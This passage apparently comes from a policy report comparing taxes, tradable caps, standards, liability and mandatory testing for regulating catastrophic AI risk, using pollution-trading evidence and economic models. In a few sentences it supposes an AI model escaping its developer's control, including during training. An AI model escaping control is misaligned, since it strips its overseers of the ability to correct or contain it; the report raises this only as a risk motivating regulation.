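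Uncertainty about the benefit, such as disagreement over the size of the harm, doesn't appear in the formula because it makes the right level of a tax and of a limit equally hard to find. The exception is when benefits and costs are linked. The models that are hardest to make safe may also be the most dangerous, and a tax would then lead firms to cut risk least where cutting it was worth most. Weitzman showed that such a link favors the limit.

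#### Why the rule doesn't justify standards

Weitzman's basic model has only one producer, so it compares a tax with a limit on total quantity and leaves open how several firms should share that limit. It therefore doesn't show that dangerous technologies need direct regulation.

Weitzman extends the model to several producers, each with its own fixed quota, and counts the waste from dividing the work badly among them. Suppose that five labs share the 10 units equally and that their combined costs look the same as before. In the steep case, if the labs' costs rise and fall together, the quotas keep their full $8 million advantage over a tax. If the costs vary independently, the advantage disappears, because the errors partly cancel out in the total and a tax lets the labs with low costs do more. Weitzman expected the costs of firms with similar technology to move nearly together, and this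 may well apply to AI labs.

Weitzman pointed out in a footnote that even then, officials could do better than separate quotas by fixing the total and letting firms trade shares of it, as J. H. Dales had proposed in 1968. Someone who fears that damage will rise steeply has reason to want a fixed total, but a tradable cap would provide one at lower cost than separate quotas.

Many standards don't fix total risk. If the law limits the risk of each model, total risk still grows with the number of models. A mandated safeguard is even less like the limit Weitzman analyzed, since it fixes a method and leaves the amount of risk reduction uncertain. We therefore can't use his rule to decide for or against such standards or safeguards.

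### What happened when power plants traded

The first large test of the economists' advice was the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990. It eventually capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Plants received allowances, which they could trade or save. The program covered the 110 dirtiest plants from 1995 and nearly all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000.

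In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) estimated each plant's costs of cutting emissions and how much trading could save. Compared with a uniform limit on emissions per unit of fuel energy, they expected trading to save $784 million a year in the long run, or 43% of the cost of meeting that limit. Compared with forcing plants to install *scrubbers*, devices that remove sulfur from the smoke, they expected it to save almost $1.6 billion. In the two-lab example, a 43% saving would require marginal costs to rise almost five times as steeply at one lab as at the other.

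Half of the larger figure comes from the choice between two prescriptive requirements, though economists often cite these savings against such requirements in general. The two are a scrubber rule, which is a mandated safeguard, and the emissions limit, which is a performance standard. Under the limit, a plant could switch to low-sulfur coal instead of building a scrubber, and by 1995 that coal had become much cheaper. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the freedom to exploit such changes had reduced costs more than trading itself had. The fall in coal prices and better technology would have made a uniform limit cheaper too, although officials had credited the market because allowances sold for about $100 when some had predicted $1,500.

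Most of the gains from trading also did not appear at first. Carlson and colleagues found that plants spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. They thought companies needed time to learn, and some state regulators had encouraged scrubbers to protect jobs in high-sulfur coal mining.

In *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017) compared the actual choices of 761 generating units in 2002, when the full program was running, with a simulated uniform standard that produced the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year, roughly 20% of compliance costs, and health damage was $170 million lower. The savings were much smaller than the earlier forecast, though Chan and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. Their standard was looser than the program's eventual cap, and they left out the benefit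 of saving allowances for later years.

They also estimated that if no plant in the program had traded, total emissions would have been the same, but health damage would have been $2.1 billion lower, with about 390 fewer deaths. Plants in thinly populated western areas had sold allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where more people breathed the smoke. Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $2.1 billion from the $200 million, because the two figures cover different sets of plants and different alternatives. The result still shows that trading under a cap can move pollution to where it does more harm without changing the total.

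#### Does location matter for AI?

Location matters much less for a global catastrophe. An engineered pandemic could spread around the world from any country, and an AI system that escaped human control might do so too. A one-in-a-million chance of either is about as bad at Northgate as at its rival, so if firms could trade units of catastrophic risk, a sale would not shift the danger onto any particular group of neighbors. Location still matters for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack on one country's power grid.

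But firms would have to trade allowances for a proxy such as computing power, and one firm could buy them up for a single giant training run, which brings back a similar problem. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's model to such cases. It shows that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the government adjusts the exchange rate between them. This is a better reason than Weitzman's original rule for limiting each training run separately.

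#### RECLAIM's generous cap

A trading program can also fail because its cap is too loose. In 1994, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, replaced many of the older command-and-control rules for nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides in the Los Angeles area. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's evaluation, *Lessons in Environmental Markets and Innovation* (2002), allowances exceeded actual emissions by roughly 40 to 60% in the first two years. Firms therefore had little reason to cut emissions. *L.A. Air Pollution Trading Gets Low Marks from EPA*, by PEER, a campaign group that opposed wider use of trading, quotes the agency's finding that emissions fell far less than planned, and far less than they probably would have under the old rules.

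The local regulator, South Coast AQMD, defended the program. Its *RECLAIM* (2007) reports that between 1994 and 2005 nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 62% and sulfur oxide emissions by 50%, at facilities that decades of command-and-control rules had already cleaned up. Both accounts can be true, since the allowances shrank every year and eventually fell below what the facilities wanted to emit. But the regulator is now moving the nitrogen oxide program back to command and control, with required pollution-control equipment, according to its *RECLAIM Transition*.

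RECLAIM's cap was set too high, and officials can just as easily set a standard too weak. A tax is less vulnerable to this mistake because even a low tax makes some cuts worthwhile, while a cap above actual emissions has no effect. Proposed caps on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand, so officials could easily choose one too high to limit any training.

### The case for taxes and a reply

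Masur and Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, think US regulators should use Pigouvian taxes far more often, mainly because regulators need less information to set a tax than to mandate a safeguard. To decide whether to order a $20 million safeguard, officials must know both how much harm it prevents and that it costs $20 million. To set a tax, they need to know only the harm, and the firm then compares the tax with the cost of the safeguard. They consider a tradable cap better than command and control but more vulnerable than a tax to mistakes about costs.

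They also argue that a tax encourages invention. Officials can't estimate the cost of technology that doesn't exist yet, so they write standards around what is already available. A tax rewards a firm for going further. If Northgate discovered a method that halved its marginal cost of cutting risk, it would save $6.25 million under the standard of 5 units. Under the $8 million tax, it would cut 16 units instead of 8 and gain $32 million. This may be the best argument for a price in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

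Masur and Posner could find few real Pigouvian taxes. Their best example is a 1989 US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals, which charged for each chemical in proportion to the damage it could do. As far as they could tell, the Environmental Protection Agency had never imposed a Pigouvian tax, though they believe existing statutes would allow it. They suggest this is because regulators wrongly assume only Congress can tax, and because interest groups prefer standards. Standards bring customers to firms that sell the required equipment and protect established firms from new competitors that can't afford to comply.

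Economists admit that a tax doesn't help officials value the harm. Their comparison is also a little unfair to standards, because officials need precise figures for harm and cost only if they want the best possible standard.

Grossman and Cole (1999), in *When is Command-and-Control Efficient?*, give the best legal reply. They argue that critics often treat a rule as doing no net good merely because some alternative would do better. Of ten studies that economists commonly cited against command and control, they count only one as truly empirical and the rest as simulations or forecasts. That study, of air quality in the lower Delaware Valley, found that a uniform emissions charge was the cheapest policy in one case and the most expensive in another, and it left out the cost of monitoring.

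Monitoring is central to their argument. A tax or trading scheme requires someone to measure what each firm emits, whereas an inspector can check fairly easily whether a scrubber is installed and running. Trading is likely to have the lower total cost when pollution is expensive to cut and cheap to measure. Command and control may cost less when the reverse is true, because the cost of measuring would use up the small savings from trading.

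Grossman and Cole think Congress faced the second situation when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The whole country had 86 monitors for sulfur dioxide and one for ozone, and half of the state agencies had fewer than ten budgeted positions. They quote a writer from 1969 who said that direct regulation let the government act "even though it has almost no idea of relevant measurements". By 1990, continuous smokestack monitors had become affordable enough for Congress to require them for the acid rain program, and the approach to regulation that had been sensible in 1970 was becoming outdated.

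Cole accepts in a later paper that economic instruments can reduce emissions at lower cost than command and control, according to the abstract reproduced in Environment, Law, and History's *Explaining the Persistence of 'Command-and-Control' in US Environmental Law* (2017). He asks why American law still relies so heavily on the older approach, and finds that neither habit, interest groups nor efficiency fully explains it.

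AI regulators seem closer to Congress's position in 1970 than in 1990, since they can count chips but have no way to measure a model's catastrophic risk. But Grossman and Cole's argument also depends on precautions being cheap. If making a model safe meant giving up most of its capabilities, and some labs could do this at far lower cost than others, a tax or tradable cap could save enough to pay for extensive monitoring.

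## Can a tax match a harm that people disagree about?

To set a Pigouvian tax, officials must quantify the harm, and people disagree enormously about how much harm to expect from catastrophic AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, while his fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton dismiss such fears as overblown.

Weitzman's rule doesn't cover disagreement about the harm. That disagreement matters because a firm acts on its own estimate, which may be far lower than the regulator's.

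*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) concludes that ordinary Pigouvian taxes fall short when developers and regulators disagree, and that mandatory testing followed by an approval decision does better. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that a tax on expected harm is optimal, and that a tax is never worse than a ban on using a harmful technology. Both results are correct within their models, so the choice between them depends on which model more closely resembles a possible AI catastrophe.

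### One release, two estimates

Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and could do $100 billion of harm to other people. The developer puts the chance of that harm at 0.1%, and the regulator puts it at 2%. For simplicity, assume the $1 billion is the only benefit of the release.

| | By the developer's estimate | By the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 0.1% | 2% |
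| Expected harm | $0.1 billion | $2 billion |
| Net value of the release to society | +$0.9 billion | −$1 billion |

If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm its model causes, the developer expects to pay $100 million, because it multiplies the full $100 billion of harm by its own estimate of the probability. It therefore releases the model and expects to keep $900 million. It would do so even if it could pay the full $100 billion.

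The regulator could raise the charge above the actual harm. To stop this release, the charge would have to exceed $1 trillion, or ten times the harm. But a developer that put the chance of harm at 0.01% would still release at any charge below $10 trillion, so the regulator can't choose the right multiple without knowing how likely the developer thinks the harm is.

A tax paid before the release avoids this problem. If the regulator charges its own estimate of the expected harm, $2 billion, the developer loses $1 billion by releasing the model, so it holds the model back. The developer's opinion of the risk doesn't matter, because it owes the tax whether or not a disaster follows. The regulator's estimate doesn't have to be very accurate either, since any probability above 1% leads to a tax larger than the $1 billion the developer would earn from the release.

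The tax only replaces the developer's guess with the regulator's, though, which is an improvement only if the regulator's guess is better. If the true chance is 0.1%, the tax has cost society $900 million.

When people disagree about a harm, charging developers for it after it occurs can fail, but a tax set in advance can still lead a developer to make the right yes-or-no decision. The tax is less reliable when the developer also has to decide how widely to test.

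### A model with a test release

Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer and N identical households over two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or beta test it with a limited group. In the second, it releases the product fully or withdraws it. Each user adds to a harm that falls on every household, such as fraud or political polarization, and the harm could be catastrophic.

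Write u for what a user gains from the product, after subtracting any harm it does to that user. One more user also does some expected harm to each household, which the regulator puts at r and the developer at d. The regulator wants a full release if

u ≥ (N + χ)r,

where χ is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm as a household does, and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. The developer can charge users the full u, so without regulation it releases if

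u ≥ χd.

The developer leaves out the harm to the N households and may also underestimate the harm to itself. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that no developer is more pessimistic than the regulator, and that neither side changes its mind just because the other disagrees.

A test on m users reveals something about the harm with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and κ is the number of users needed to be certain of an answer. A larger test is more likely to produce an answer but does more harm in the meantime. When the product looks too risky for immediate release, the regulator's ideal test has

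m\* = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares the expected later benefit per household of deciding with the test results against the immediate net harm from one more tester. An optimistic developer thinks the results will probably be good, so its Λ is higher and it wants a bigger test.

#### Charging for harm, before or after

The first result about policy, Proposition 3, is a textbook one. If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs, charging the developer for the harm that actually occurs produces the first best, with the developer choosing the right test and making the right final decision without further orders. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to pay less than the regulator expects, so it releases products that the regulator would withdraw, as in the $100 billion example.

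Proposition 4 says that taxes set in advance can still produce the first best if the regulator knows the developer's beliefs. For the final release, the tax per user is

Nr + χ(r − d).

Nr is the regulator's estimate of the expected harm to households. The other term corrects for the developer's optimism about its own losses. If the disaster in the example would also cost the developer $10 billion, the regulator would put the developer's expected loss at $200 million, while the developer would put it at only $10 million, so the tax would need to be $190 million higher. The tax on the test release needs another correction, because an optimistic developer is also too optimistic about what a test is likely to lead to.

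But the regulator usually can't observe d. If it asks, every developer has a reason to overstate the harm it expects, since the correction is smaller for more pessimistic developers. A company could tell investors for years that its product was safe and then tell the tax office that it expected serious harm.

#### What the regulator can do without knowing beliefs

Proposition 5 describes the best *linear* tax, one with a constant rate per user, when beliefs are private. In the second period, the regulator sets the tax at zero if it wants the product released and takes all the revenue if it doesn't, which leads every developer to the right final decision. In the first period, the same rate applies to developers with different beliefs. The more optimistic ones test on too many people and the others on too few, so the outcome generally falls short of the first best.

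Under Proposition 6, the regulator instead limits the test to m\* users and later approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Every developer wants a test at least that large, so they all choose exactly m\*. The regulator can set the limit using only its own beliefs, and the outcome is the first best.

"Mandatory testing" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the rule stops developers from testing on too many people but wouldn't make a reluctant developer test more. In this report's terms, the first stage is a cap on users and the second is a license. The license resembles a performance standard, because the product must meet a set condition before full release, but the model doesn't require any particular safeguard. No AI law now in force has both stages. The European Commission's power to order an AI model off the market comes closest to the second.

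### How far the result reaches

The advantage over a tax may be small. In an example with 100 million households, a test on 10 million people is certain to reveal the harm and a test on 2.5 million has an even chance (α is ½). If Λ is 0.1, the regulator's ideal test has 2.5 million users. The developer doesn't suffer from the harm and is equally likely to be either of two kinds, which differ in how likely they think good results are.

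| Policy | Test by the more optimistic developer | Test by the less optimistic one | Share of the possible gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2.5 million users | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 100% |
| Best single tax, if they expect good results with 90% and 60% probability | 3.3 million | 1.5 million | 96% |
| Best single tax, if they expect them with 90% and 30% probability | 3.6 million | 0.4 million | 80% |

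The tax does badly only when developers differ a lot in how optimistic they are. If they were all equally optimistic, and the regulator knew how optimistic, a single rate would set the right test for all of them.

A more complicated tax can also match the limit exactly. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax under which a developer pays nothing if it tests on exactly the right number of people. Otherwise, it pays all its revenue plus the future profit it might hope to gain from the test. Lawyers would call this a fine for breaking a rule. The result is therefore an argument against a constant price per user, but it doesn't apply to a tax that jumps at the right point.

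Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator knows u, the value of the product, and uses it to decide between approval and withdrawal. A regulator that could estimate the harm but not the value might do better to follow Masur and Posner, charge for the harm and let the firm decide.

Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so "first best" means the best outcome as the regulator sees it, and any mistake the regulator makes about the harm doesn't count against it. If developers know their products better than officials do, their optimism may be justified, and strict limits would then block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charges for actual harm work well when developers are much better informed and disagreement is limited. Their analysis concerns honest disagreement over a risk that neither side understands, which fairly describes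 much of the argument over catastrophic AI risk.

#### If a release can't be undone

In the main model, a product that the regulator withdraws after the first period does no harm in the second. This assumption fits a chatbot on the developer's own servers, which the developer can switch off, but not an AI model whose weights have been published or stolen.

Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case, in which the second period has no weight (β = 0 in their notation). Testing then has no value, because no later decision depends on it. The regulator allows products whose benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. A tax that took all the revenue from the forbidden products would have the same effect, so approval loses its advantage over a tax.

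That special case is rather crude, because a real regulator would still want to learn from a small, well-guarded test before an irreversible public release. The main model can handle this if the test itself is reversible. But one tester with access to a dangerous AI model might be enough to start a pandemic, and an AI model that escaped its developer's control could do so before it had any outside users. Limiting the number of testers reduces the first danger but does little about the second. Laboratory tests avoid some of this exposure if they are reliable.

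Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer does this if it would itself suffer enough from the harm, but it still tests on more people than the regulator would like. The researchers say that people often found voluntary restriction implausible when they first presented the paper. But in April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model meant to reveal risks before wider use.

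In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough on its own. They recommended combining testing with liability, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. In the 2026 version, they still recommend mandatory testing but combine it with approval instead of liability.

### Why Gans prefers prices

Gans studies two rival technologies, A and B, either of which may prove harmful. Firms choose which one to use, and scientists choose which one to improve. Using a technology in the first period may reveal that it is harmful. If no harm appears, everyone becomes more confident that it is safe. The regulator steps in at the start of the second period.

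Gans states in Proposition 3 that a tax equal to each technology's expected harm leads to the best outcome, given a technical assumption about how research effort turns into success. The tax corrects the choices of both firms and scientists. But Gans doubts that politicians could tax a technology for harm that nobody has yet observed, so he also compares policies that apply only once there is proof of harm. A ban on research does worst. A ban on use does better, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well as the tax.

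A tax can be better than a ban because a harmful technology may improve enough to be worth using. Suppose the first version of technology A is worth $10 billion, an improved version would be worth $20 billion, and either would do $15 billion of harm. A tax of $15 billion keeps the first version off the market but allows the improved one, which leaves society $5 billion better off. A ban stops both and removes any reason to improve A. Gans finds that it can be best to put more research into a technology after it has proved harmful, so that its benefits come to exceed its harm.

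#### Why liability does better still

In Proposition 8, liability improves on a tax in a narrow case, when technology A has proved harmful and technology B is only under suspicion. The tax then falls on A alone, so too many firms switch to B. Under liability, firms that use B take into account that they may have to pay if it turns out badly. If both technologies have proved harmful, liability and the tax have exactly the same effect.

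Liability does better than the tax here because Gans doesn't allow the tax to cover suspected harm. It couldn't improve on the tax in Proposition 3, which covers suspected harm and is already optimal. The comparison is still useful for politics, since legislators may well refuse to tax a danger that no one has seen, such as a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

Everyone in the model also agrees on the probability of harm. Firms that use B therefore expect the same bill as the regulator does. The developer in the $100 billion example expects a bill one-twentieth as large, so Proposition 8 doesn't apply to it.

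#### What changes for a catastrophe

Gans assumes that the harm is never more than twice the value of a first version, and that its probability is at most one half. Under these assumptions, the expected harm can't exceed the value of the first version, so it is always worthwhile to start using a new technology and see what happens.

In the $100 billion example, the harm is 100 times the developer's gain. The regulator estimates that even the *expected* harm is twice the gain, which makes trying the technology a bad bet, while the developer's estimate makes it a good one. Gans's assumption about expected harm therefore settles this disagreement in the developer's favor.

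Gans says that greater harm strengthens the case for bans. If a technology is known to cause harm that exceeds the value of even its improved version, nobody should use it. A tax equal to the harm would also stop its use, so the tax and the ban are equally good in his model. Outside the model, the ban has a practical advantage because officials need to establish only that the harm outweighs any likely benefit, not whether the right tax is $100 billion or $10 trillion. Liability does much worse than either while the harm is only suspected, because firms in his model never pay more than they gain.

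The other important assumption is that society learns about harm only by using a technology. This is reasonable for biased hiring software or customer service mistakes, where early victims give officials a reason to act. For an engineered pandemic, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. Gans also considers the case where laboratory research can reveal harm too, and finds that this is a reason to adopt the technology more cautiously and do the research first.

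His results are therefore a good guide to many everyday harms of AI, which firms can pay for and society can survive. Few people who worry about catastrophic risks would accept his assumptions for those risks.

### Different taxes for different sectors

Encouraging research into a harmful technology makes less sense if the technology becomes more dangerous as it improves. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that it does. In the paper's model, sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it by then won't be able to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more optimistic.

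They find that society should adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later. In one example, they assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and damage of one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the potential damage also grows faster. Private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of that damage.

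A separate tax for each sector can fix this completely. The rate that Acemoglu and Lensman derive, as a share of what the new technology produces in a sector, is

μλη(δ − γ) / (ρ − g).

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so. The chance that the sector can't switch back is η. Damage to society is δ times output, of which the firm bears γ. The discount rate is ρ, and g is the technology's growth rate. They use λ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.04 in their example, which with the slower growth rate gives these taxes:

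| Yearly damage to others | Tax if μ is 20% | Tax if μ is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times output | 71% of output | 7% of output |
| 4 times output | 143% of output | 14% of output |

The tax is proportional to the probability μ, so two officials whose estimates of μ differ tenfold will also differ tenfold on the tax. In the sector with the greater damage, the higher tax would stop all use of the technology, while the lower one would add a charge that many firms could afford. Acemoglu and Lensman avoid the question of whose probability to use by assuming that everyone starts with the same one.

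Acemoglu and Lensman accept that sector-specific taxes require very detailed information and may be hard to implement. A single tax for all sectors is simpler but often fails, because it can delay adoption without changing which sectors adopt first. The sectors that risk the least damage to themselves always adopt first, even if they endanger others the most. They give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

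When sector-specific taxes aren't feasible, officials can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a time and let the others use it freely. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation. They also find that combining such a rule with a single tax is generally better than using either alone, though they don't prove that the rule always beats the tax.

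This advice fits harms that depend on where people use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, similarly argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. But a ban on AI in schools or on social media wouldn't stop a thief from taking a model's weights, or a model from escaping during training. Those dangers call for a stricter rule on frontier development itself.

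Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting, at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Delay is then informative and has fairly small downsides. In Gans's main model, people learn nothing from delay. Frontier AI seems to lie between the two, because researchers can study a model without releasing it but can't find out everything the public will do with it. A limited test release makes the most sense in such intermediate cases.

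#### A tax and a limit together

Other economists have looked for rules that work well even when officials don't know how a developer learns about its technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), find that the best such rule combines a fixed tax with a hard quota, which officials can raise or lower as they become more or less confident about safety. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly recommends a cap that changes as new information arrives, for a developer that learns both by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass. A regulator could follow this policy without committing to it in advance.

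These are limits on quantity, like Guerreiro and colleagues' limit on the number of testers. They support direct control over how far a developer may go, which is different from ordering it to encrypt its weights.

### Getting firms to reveal their risk

If regulators can't see what developers know, they could try to get developers to reveal it. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article for the Wall Street Journal, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argues that AI regulators often can't observe a firm's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that firms take advantage of this. He thinks broad rules can backfire. He says companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgment, because the legal risk wasn't worth it. This is an anecdote from an interested adviser, and it concerns discrimination rather than catastrophe, but regulators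 face the same information problem in both cases.

In *WSJ Opinion*, aritang illustrates his remedy, a menu of rules, with two tracks. A firm can give a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules, or it can keep its secrets and face strict liability, with penalties that match the cost to society. Regulators don't have to know beforehand which firms are dangerous, because each firm's choice of track reveals it.

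Suppose two firms are each considering a release worth $1 billion that could cause $100 billion of harm. One knows its risk of causing that harm is 0.1%, and the other knows its risk is 2%. An audit would cost the safe firm $50 million, while the dangerous firm would lose $3 billion once the auditor found the problem.

| | Expected cost of the audit track | Expected cost of the liability track | Choice |
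|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a 0.1% risk | $50 million | $100 million | Audit |
| Firm with a 2% risk | $3 billion | $2 billion | Liability |

The safe firm accepts the audit and releases its model. The dangerous firm chooses liability, then withholds its model because the expected penalty is more than the release would earn.

Now suppose the second firm sincerely believes its risk is 0.1%. It expects a clean audit, so it chooses the same track as the safe firm. A good auditor may still catch the problem, but the regulator could have achieved the same result by ordering an audit for every firm. If an audit cost a safe firm $150 million instead, both firms would choose liability. The mistaken firm would then release its model, like the developer at the start of this section.

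Aritang also mentions this weakness, noting that some companies, such as startups still learning about their own systems, don't know how risky they are. A menu can reveal what a firm knows, but a firm developing frontier AI may know as little about its risks as the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues think this shared ignorance is the central problem, and that regulators should therefore put more effort into producing new evidence than into extracting what developers already know.

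## What if the regulator can see the safeguard but not the risk?

AI inspectors can confirm that a developer has installed a filter to block questions about bioweapons, but they can't measure the danger that remains. Pollution inspectors often have the same problem. They can examine the filter on a boiler without knowing how many hours a year the boiler runs.

Grossman and Cole saw such gaps in measurement as a reason to prefer command and control. In *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, Montero (2005) asks whether tradable permits can keep their cost advantage despite these gaps. His model grew out of a program in Santiago, Chile, where officials inspect about 600 boilers, ovens and heaters every year and estimate the most each could emit.

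### Permits for estimated emissions

In Montero's model, a firm produces q units of output, and each unit causes one unit of pollution if the firm does nothing about it. Abatement technology removes a share x of the pollution, so the firm emits

e = (1 − x)q.

The regulator sees x but not q. Under a standard, every firm must install the same x. Under a permit scheme, the regulator multiplies each firm's emission rate, 1 − x, by an assumed output, such as the most that any firm could produce. Each firm must hold permits equal to that product, and firms may trade permits.

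Suppose a small firm produces 2 units and a large one produces 10, and the regulator assumes 10 for both.

| Policy | x at the small firm | x at the large firm | Estimated emissions | Actual emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Permits, if abatement is cheaper for the small firm | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Permits, if abatement is cheaper for the large firm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.8 |

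In the second row, trading moves the technology to the firm that produces almost nothing. The regulator still counts 10 units, but actual emissions rise by more than half. In the third row, trading cuts actual emissions to less than half of what the standard allows.

Trading also saves money, sometimes enough to justify the extra pollution. Suppose removing a share x costs the small firm 50x² + 10x million dollars and the large firm 50x² + 90x million. Under permits, the small firm removes 0.9 and the large firm 0.1, at a total cost of $59 million. The standard costs them $75 million. Permits save $16 million but add 3.2 units of emissions, so they are worse than the standard if each unit causes more than $5 million of harm.

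A tax on estimated emissions has the same flaw. In Montero's model, if the tax equals the permit price, every firm makes the same choices as it would under permits. No rule based on x alone can produce the first-best outcome, even if the regulator knows every firm's costs, because such a rule can't control both a firm's technology and its output.

### When a standard does better

Montero (2002), in *Trading quasi-emission permits*, writes the comparison between the best permit scheme and the best standard in a compact form. If abatement has no effect on what it costs a firm to produce, the advantage of permits per firm is

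Δ = (k/2) · Var(x) + h · Cov(x, q).

Here k measures how steeply the cost of abatement rises, and h is the harm from one unit of emissions. The variance and covariance describe what firms choose under permits. The first term is the saving in costs, which is never negative. The second is the change in harm, which reduces the advantage of permits when the firms that abate most produce least. In the example, k is 100, the variance of x is 0.16 and its covariance with q is −1.6, so Δ = 8 − 1.6h. The standard is therefore again better when h is above $5 million.

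Two situations favor the standard. In the first, large producers find abatement expensive, as in the second row of the table. Permits then lead mostly small producers to abate, while a standard requires every firm to abate. In the second, abatement makes it more expensive to keep producing. Under permits, the firms that abate most then also cut their output, so dirtier firms account for more of total output. A standard largely avoids this because all firms install similar technology. Montero proves that a standard can do better than permits only if at least one of these conditions holds.

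Similar abatement costs also favor the standard, but only alongside one of those conditions. If firms had identical costs, they would make the same choices under either policy. But as the differences shrink, the saving from permits shrinks faster than the extra harm they cause. If the cost gap in the example were half as large, the firms would choose 0.7 and 0.3 under permits, and the standard would be better if a unit did more than $2.5 million of harm.

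Montero assumes that every unit of pollution does equal harm. He notes that if each additional unit does more harm than the last, whichever policy leads to lower emissions looks better.

### Adding a minimum standard to permits

A regulator can also use both tools. Montero considers a *hybrid* in which firms trade permits but none of them may install less than a required minimum x. He calculates social welfare for three combinations of conditions, on a scale where only the comparisons matter:

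| Conditions | Standard alone | Permits alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that abate produce more; large producers abate cheaply | 123.6 | 164.7 | 164.7 |
| Firms that abate produce less; large producers abate cheaply | 82.0 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Firms that abate produce less; large producers find abatement expensive | 79.7 | 73.4 | 81.8 |

In the first case, the best hybrid has no minimum, so it is the same as the permit scheme. In the last, the standard does better than permits, but the hybrid does better than both. The hybrid's minimum is only 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the best standard on its own, because the permit price gives firms a reason to go beyond the minimum.

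The best hybrid almost never reduces to a standard alone. In Montero's example of a case where it does, abatement costs vary much less than production costs, and the two are perfectly negatively correlated. His results therefore support combining a required minimum with a price more than they support replacing the price with a requirement.

He gives Santiago's diesel buses as an example of where a hybrid would help. Buses tend to run less after switching to natural gas, and the older, less-used buses are the most likely to switch. These are the two conditions that favor a standard, so he suggests adding an emission standard for buses if the city brings them into the permit program.

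### What the Santiago program showed

Santiago set up its program in 1992 to reduce dust from larger boilers, industrial ovens and building heaters, which produced only about 5% of the city's dust emissions in 2000. Inspectors measured the dust in the exhaust and the maximum flow of gas, and officials assumed that every source ran around the clock. The sources that reported their hours for 1993 had run 39% of the time on average, with wide variation. Officials believed that assuming the maximum would keep actual emissions from rising. Montero points out that the choice of assumed output makes no difference, because it only changes the number of permits that firms need.

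Montero tested the theory on 407 sources between 1996 and 1999. Heavily used sources tended to abate less, which favors a standard. But sources that abated more also increased their use, perhaps because a firm that has paid for expensive equipment such as a filter can then run cheaply. The two effects canceled out, so the covariance between abatement and use was about zero. Montero concludes that permits led to about the same emissions as an equivalent standard would have, at lower cost. He estimates that the advantage of permits was 39% smaller than it would have been without the two effects.

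The evidence for this conclusion is fairly thin. Montero had no data on the firms' costs, so he inferred the savings from differences in their behavior. Weak enforcement delayed trading until the end of 1996. Cheap natural gas then arrived from Argentina, and so many sources switched to it that by 1999 estimated emissions were 1,665 kilograms a day, far below the roughly 4,088 that permits allowed. Permit prices fell from $17,000 to $3,000 between late 1996 and mid-1998. For much of the period, gas prices probably influenced abatement more than permits did, so the results may not show how firms would trade under a tight cap.

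Montero, Sanchez and Katz (2002) found in *A Market-Based Environmental Policy Experiment in Chile* that giving firms free permits based on their past emissions had an unexpected benefit. It gave firms a reason to declare emissions that officials might otherwise have missed. In a later review, Coria and Sterner were more critical, blaming excess permits, high transaction costs, unclear penalties and repeated rule changes for making permit trading unattractive.

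### Is an AI safeguard like a filter on a boiler?

Montero's work is not about AI. Treating x as a developer's visible safeguards and q as the hidden use of its models is only an analogy, and it fits some dangers better than others.

Mandating safeguards works fairly well for frequent misuse such as fraud. Each additional use of a model adds a little expected harm, and a safeguard prevents some share of it. Outsiders can't easily see how much a model is used, particularly inside the company that built it, but Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one.

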